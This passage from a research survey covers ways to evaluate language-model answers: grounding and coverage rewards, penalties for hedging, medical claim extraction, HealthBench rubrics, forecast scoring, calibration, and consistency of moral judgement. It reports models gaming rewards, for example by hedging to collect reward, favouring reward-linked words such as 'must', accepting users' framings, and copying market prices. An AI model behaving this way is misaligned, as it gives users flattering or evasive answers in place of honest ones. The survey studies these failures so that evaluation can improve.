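| Grounding, detail, relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| Grounding, coverage, relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |
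| Coverage | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

When grounding was the only reward, the number of claims fell by 27% in one model and 56% in the other, and coverage fell too. Adding general rewards for detail and relevance restored the claim count in Qwen3-4B but had almost no effect on the DeepSeek model. Rewarding rubric coverage worked in both models, though grounding improved less. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses checklists to reward both recall and precision. Preparing the checklists takes about 20 hours, after which answers can be scored without web searches.

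The creative-writing results are the most relevant to excluded content, because stories contain almost nothing for a factuality scorer to check. After training on grounding alone, Qwen3-4B's win rate on creative prompts against a fixed comparison model fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 4.6% to 1.6%. Training on checkable sentences evidently changed how the models wrote other kinds of text. With the mixed reward, the rates were 29.2% and 5.8%, both higher than before training. A rubric can also require content that a factuality score leaves out, such as a warning or a recommendation, so scoring coverage rewards the model for keeping it.

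Rubrics do not stop a model from hedging the points they require. The most direct countermeasure comes from image captioning, where *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) treats hedging as a way of gaming the reward. A judge model compares a caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and counts a hedge as an error when the image clearly settles the matter. The reward also falls as phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" accumulate:

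reward × exp(−c × max(0, hedges − free quota))

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and longer captions get a larger penalty-free quota. If the comparison finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, which keeps short, noncommittal descriptions from earning a perfect reward. The experiments also tested rewards based on one overall score for the caption, which reduced invented details but made the captions much shorter and left out more of what was in the picture.

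Applying the hedge penalty to chatbot answers would be difficult. A grader can often tell from an image whether "a red or orange car" was needlessly vague, but may not be able to tell from a search whether "could cause liver damage" reflects real scientific doubt. Once an answer had used its allowed number of hedges, a penalty based only on counting phrases would penalise an honest "probably" in a forecast as much as an evasive one.

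## Other ways to assess advice, predictions, hedges and value judgements

Evaluators can still assess much of what a factuality score leaves out, but they need more than an isolated claim. Depending on the content, they may need the user's circumstances, a date, a probability or the whole argument.

### Rewriting advice as factual claims

Advice usually rests on a factual claim, which an extractor can try to state. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) uses an extraction prompt to do this for medical answers. The model turns an instruction to do something into a statement that "doing something is helpful for some conditions". It removes openings such as "I recommend", keeps any condition in the sentence, and leaves out personal experiences and accounts of past events.

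For example, one answer says that if the tests a patient wants are rare or uncommon, the doctor may recommend a specialist. FActScore's prompt turned this into three claims, including "The tests are rare," which the answer never asserted. The MedScore version is "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful."

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two collections. AskDocsAI has 300 answers based on verified doctors' replies on the Reddit forum AskDocs. A Llama model rewrote the replies in friendlier language without adding medical content. PUMA has 10,067 answers that members of the public wrote on Yahoo.

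| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskDocsAI: claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| AskDocsAI: zero-claim rate | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| PUMA: claims per answer | 13.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| PUMA: zero-claim rate | 0% | 10.1% | 53.7% |
| Hand check: valid claims | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 9 of 10 |

VeriScore's low claim counts are expected because its prompt excludes advice. They may also reflect the style of the AskDocsAI answers, in which the chatbot relays a conversation ("I spoke to your doctor and they recommend..."). An extractor that skips personal experiences could therefore skip the medical content too. The two methods also used different models, GPT-4o-mini for MedScore and a small extractor trained for the task for VeriScore.

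Huang and colleagues treat an AskDocsAI answer with no claims as an omission, since a doctor's reply nearly always contains some medical fact. That is reasonable, but a zero-claim rate of 0% doesn't show that the claims are good. FActScore also achieved 0%, and most of its claims in the hand check were unusable.

The hand check covered only three answers, and two of the paper's authors did the labelling. Even if every claim were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of valid claims would be about 56–83% for MedScore and 60–98% for VeriScore. The check therefore can't establish which method produces the larger share, but it suggests that MedScore finds more valid claims in total, 28 against 9. Six of MedScore's 39 claims were unverifiable, and four had lost a condition or modifier, an error the method was designed to prevent.

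A larger, automatic check used PUMA's existing labels, which mark passages as suggestions, information, causes, experiences or questions. On average, 82% of VeriScore's claims in an answer came from passages with checkable content, compared with 65% of MedScore's. Huang and colleagues then scored each answer −1 if it had checkable content but yielded no claims, which put MedScore ahead, 63% to 47%. If the adjusted figures average the answers with claims and the penalised ones, scoring the penalised answers 0 instead of −1 would put VeriScore slightly ahead, at about 67% to 64%.

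Rewriting advice can also remove what made it dangerous. One PUMA answer recommends treating a fever by bathing in lukewarm water and rubbing alcohol. Doctors warn against this because the body can absorb or inhale a toxic amount of alcohol. MedScore produced the claims that bathing in lukewarm water is a suggested method for managing a fever and that "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water." Both could pass, the second because the two liquids can physically be mixed.

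Even the prompt's own examples can omit the conditions attached to advice. In one, a doctor advises a patient recovering from surgery to increase activity gradually once the soreness starts to subside. One of the example claims is "Gradually increasing activities helps people with soreness return to normal self." It omits the surgery and the timing, so it would also apply to someone with a fresh injury.

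"Helpful" is also a low standard. Ibuprofen is helpful for a fever, so a search would support that claim even if the patient had dengue and should not take it. To catch the error, the extractor would have to add the patient's condition to the claim, and the condition may appear only in the question. The worked examples in MedScore's prompt supply the answer as context but not the question, although Huang and colleagues included the question when they tested PUMA.

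The choice of evidence changed the scores even more than the choice between MedScore and VeriScore. The table shows the share of MedScore's claims that each verifier accepted.

| Basis for the verdict | AskDocsAI | PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| OpenBioLLM's own knowledge (a medical model) | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| The doctor's original reply | 93.4% | – |
| Passages from a medical library | 63.0% | 61.3% |

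Comparing the rewritten answer with the doctor's reply shows only whether it was faithful to that reply. The library often lacked a relevant passage, so the verifier rejected some true claims. GPT-4o rated the public's answers 11 points higher than those based on doctors' replies, although Huang and colleagues describe the public's answers as generally lower in quality. Leftover claims about what "your doctor" said may explain part of this gap, because GPT-4o was instructed to answer "False" to anything it couldn't verify. Either way, the score is a poor guide to which advice to follow.

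### Grading advice against expert criteria

Checking the claims in an answer cannot reveal a missing warning. Evaluators can instead ask experts to list what a good answer to a particular question should and should not contain. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes two benchmarks of this kind, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. Both use realistic health conversations and physician-written criteria that cover accuracy, safety, completeness and whether to seek urgent care.

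Each criterion has a point value, which is negative for harmful content. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each one. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give the usual formula:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a traveller just back from a region with dengue asks what to take for a fever. A physician might write these criteria:

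- recommends paracetamol and advises against ibuprofen until a test rules out dengue (+8)
- lists warning signs that need urgent care, such as bleeding gums (+7)
- asks how long the fever has lasted (+5)
- recommends ibuprofen (−9)

An answer that lists the warning signs and asks about the fever, but recommends ibuprofen, scores (7 + 5 − 9) / 20 = 0.15. Without the recommendation, it would score 0.60. A scorer that excludes advice would give both answers the same score. However, no criterion here covers the incubation period of dengue, so an answer could get that wrong without losing points.

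HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, applies this method to 525 tasks from clinicians' work. According to OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians adjudicated each task. GPT-5.4 grades the answers against criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so the score falls by 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. In one comparison, a more verbose setting added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points before this adjustment. For an answer already over 2,000 characters, the added length would reduce the score by 3.8 points, cancelling nearly all of the gain.

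Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports overall scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical professionals, and 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Part of the gap may exist because a thorough list earns points under the criteria that a busy doctor's short reply does not. The lead over physicians was largest in writing and documentation (64.1 to 32.1) and smaller in consultations about care (51.0 to 42.7), which are closer to advice. But in a separate comparison, physicians rated answers from a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those written by other physicians. This makes it less likely that the criteria alone explain the lead, although OpenAI designed both tests and used them on its own models.

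Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, with a median of two judgements per pair of answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they judged criteria met 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was about 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the annotators of Bing Chat's answers.

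Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Most of the rest was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. More detail about the patient might therefore make grading more reliable, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

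Model graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested the model Gemma-4-31B on the same judgements and reports an F1 score of 0.698 against the physicians' labels, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against one another. However, Gemma was more lenient than HealthBench's original grader on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on general ones. No single correction can remove such a difference, so scores from different graders aren't comparable.

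Wording criteria more precisely helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a criterion alone, without the answer, predicts a grader's verdict better than chance. This may be partly because some criteria are easier to meet than others, which is not a fault in the grader. Criteria can also be too general. Dhole and colleagues asked a model to choose the better of two HealthBench answers using general one-sentence criteria, and it was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, reached 64% with no criteria.

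The criteria themselves may also be wrong. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence, so a high score may mean only that an answer matches what some physicians prefer. It proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines. This gives each criterion a source, but guidelines cover typical patients better than unusual ones.

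### Scoring predictions after the event

A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, provided that it comes with a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the average installed price of a heat pump in Britain will be below £8,000 in December 2035. If it is, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it isn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

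The formula rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. With a belief of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. Exaggeration and excessive caution both cost something, whereas a score that excludes forecasts penalises neither.

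A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a sensible 70% forecast fails three times in ten. Evaluators therefore average scores over many questions, but the average still depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Evaluators therefore need to compare forecasters on the same questions.

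The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters in FutureEval, using questions with set deadlines. One question in spring 2026 asked whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before March 15. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The result applies to the best bots rather than typical ones, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind.

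ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), supports the same conclusion. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 72% chance to every event that happened and a 28% chance to every event that didn't would score about 0.08. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

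A good score does not always reflect independent judgement. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which already combines many people's opinions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A model could therefore have outscored most forecasters by copying the price. Someone who only wants a good probability may not mind, but the score would not measure how well the model forecasts questions that have no market.

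Predictions in ordinary answers rarely include the explicit probability and clearly defined outcome that this method needs. "Prices will fall sharply by 2035" has a date but no probability, and doesn't define "sharply". An evaluator might read "will" as a 90% probability and "sharply" as a fall of at least 20%. If prices then fell by 15%, the forecast would score 0.81, which is very poor. With a threshold of 10%, it would score 0.01, which is nearly perfect. The score would depend more on the evaluator's choices than on the quality of the model's prediction.

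A forecast without a date can't be scored as a failure, because the event could still happen. A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met, for example if an answer predicts lower prices as long as subsidies continue and the subsidies end. Even a precise forecast for 2035 doesn't help anyone choose a model now, because the model will be long out of use by the time the forecast can be scored. Evaluators can test models on past events instead, but then the outcome may be in the training data or turn up in a search.

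Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by writing their own questions and asking the model for dated probabilities. This measures how well the model forecasts in general, but it does not assess the predictions in its ordinary answers.

### Testing whether hedges match the error rate

Evaluators can test hedges in a similar way. A model is calibrated if, among the claims it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are true. Testing calibration keeps hedged claims in the score and checks whether the model hedged the right ones.

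This requires the model to state its confidence as a number. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to do so for each sentence of a long answer. The model should give false sentences low confidence, but they do not count as errors in themselves. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to give each claim a probability. The model can then leave out claims below a chosen threshold, which protects the reader from doubtful claims but also means the reader never sees them.

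Calibration is too easy to achieve to be the only measure. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, 15 of them true. One model gives ten claims 90% confidence, and nine are true. It gives the other ten 60%, and six are true. Another model gives all 20 claims 75%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first model's confidence levels help the reader decide which claims to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference, averaging 0.165 for the first model and 0.188 for the second.

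Scoring whole sentences is simpler and easier for readers to follow, but many sentences mix true and false claims. A confidence of 50% in such a sentence might reflect uncertainty about all of it, or high confidence in one half and low confidence in the other. Scoring each claim avoids this problem but reintroduces the errors made when splitting sentences into claims.

Most answers express doubt in words, so an evaluator also has to decide how much confidence a word like "probably" conveys. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a lexicon of hedging phrases. A panel of language models rates how confident each phrase sounds, and the lexicon records the spread of their ratings. Another model can use the lexicon to rewrite an answer with hedges that match the intended level of confidence. Because the panel consists of models, the lexicon may not match how a patient or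 homeowner reads the same phrase.

Some words that look like hedges describe how often an event occurs rather than how sure the writer is, and a confidence score needs to separate the two. A rewriting system that took the "can" in "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding" as a sign of low confidence might change the sentence to "Ibuprofen causes stomach bleeding," which is false for most people who take it.

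Measuring calibration also requires a verdict on each claim, and verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each claim in a set, and 90% of them are true. If the verifier rejects one in six of the true claims because its search finds too little evidence, only 75% will appear correct, and the model will look overconfident. A claim such as a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation" can't be given a verdict, so the model's confidence in it can't be checked.

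Experts can judge hedging without a number. Some of HealthBench's criteria cover whether an answer expresses an appropriate degree of doubt for the question. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 19.2% of judgements about these criteria, the lowest rate among the seven groups of criteria, and on 30.0% of judgements about whether the answer sought enough context. Part of the difference could arise if answers met the hedging criteria more often, since raw disagreement falls when nearly every answer passes. Still, the figures give no reason to think that hedging is harder to grade than other aspects of medical advice. Unlike a calibration test, this method also lets experts mark an answer down for hedging on a settled medical question.

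### Testing value judgements for balance, consistency and quality of argument

Philosophers disagree about whether value judgements can be true at all, so evaluators usually measure something else, such as balance. A tester could ask a model for the best case for a $15 minimum wage, then for the best case against it, and compare the length, evidence and hedging of the two answers. This requires a pair of answers instead of one claim, and somebody has to decide which opposing requests are equivalent. Balance is a sensible aim only where reasonable people disagree, because a model that argued equally well for and against lying to patients would also pass.

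Consistency is easier to measure. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) samples five responses to each question and calculates how similar the judgements are. It also records how often other models accept a model's reasoning as coherent. The study covers 20 models and 23 moral topics across 64 countries. Other tests reverse the order of the options or vary the length of the answer, as in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025). A model that changes its verdict when the order changes is not responding to the moral question. But neither consistency nor acceptance by other models shows that a judgement is sound, because a model can defend the same cruel position every time, and models with similar training may accept one another's mistakes.

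Evaluators can also grade the argument for a value judgement, which requires seeing the whole argument. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue well also judges well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that, in each one, no action could satisfy both duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the ones it preferred.

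The model judged argument quality fairly well. It was given 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, each in both orders, and chose the same argument both times for about two-thirds of the pairs. On those pairs, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where people's preference was strongest. The table shows how training changed the model's own moral judgements.

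| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect answers to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more consistent and more direct, but its judgement did not improve. It still sided with the narrator almost as often as before, even when the other party told the same story. Its arguments used "must" and "should" more, and these words were more strongly associated with the reward than any other feature of style. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced order reversals further, to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing 29% of the time.

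These results come from one small model, and the fable test is an imperfect standard of correctness because recognising the lesson Aesop intended is closer to reading comprehension than to ethics. But the tests of framing and siding with the narrator don't depend on any moral theory. If only one party to a dispute can be right, a model that agrees with both is wrong at least once.

Human ratings of argument quality may depend heavily on presentation. Dhole and colleagues had language models convert criteria such as cogency and emotional appeal into ordinary computer programs, which check text using tools such as word lists and readability formulas. The best program chose the higher-quality argument in 91% of pairs, slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did. They caution that the language models may have seen the dataset in training, which could inflate the result. Such a program also cannot check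 whether an argument's premises are true or its conclusion is right, and a writer who knew its rules could satisfy them with a bad argument.
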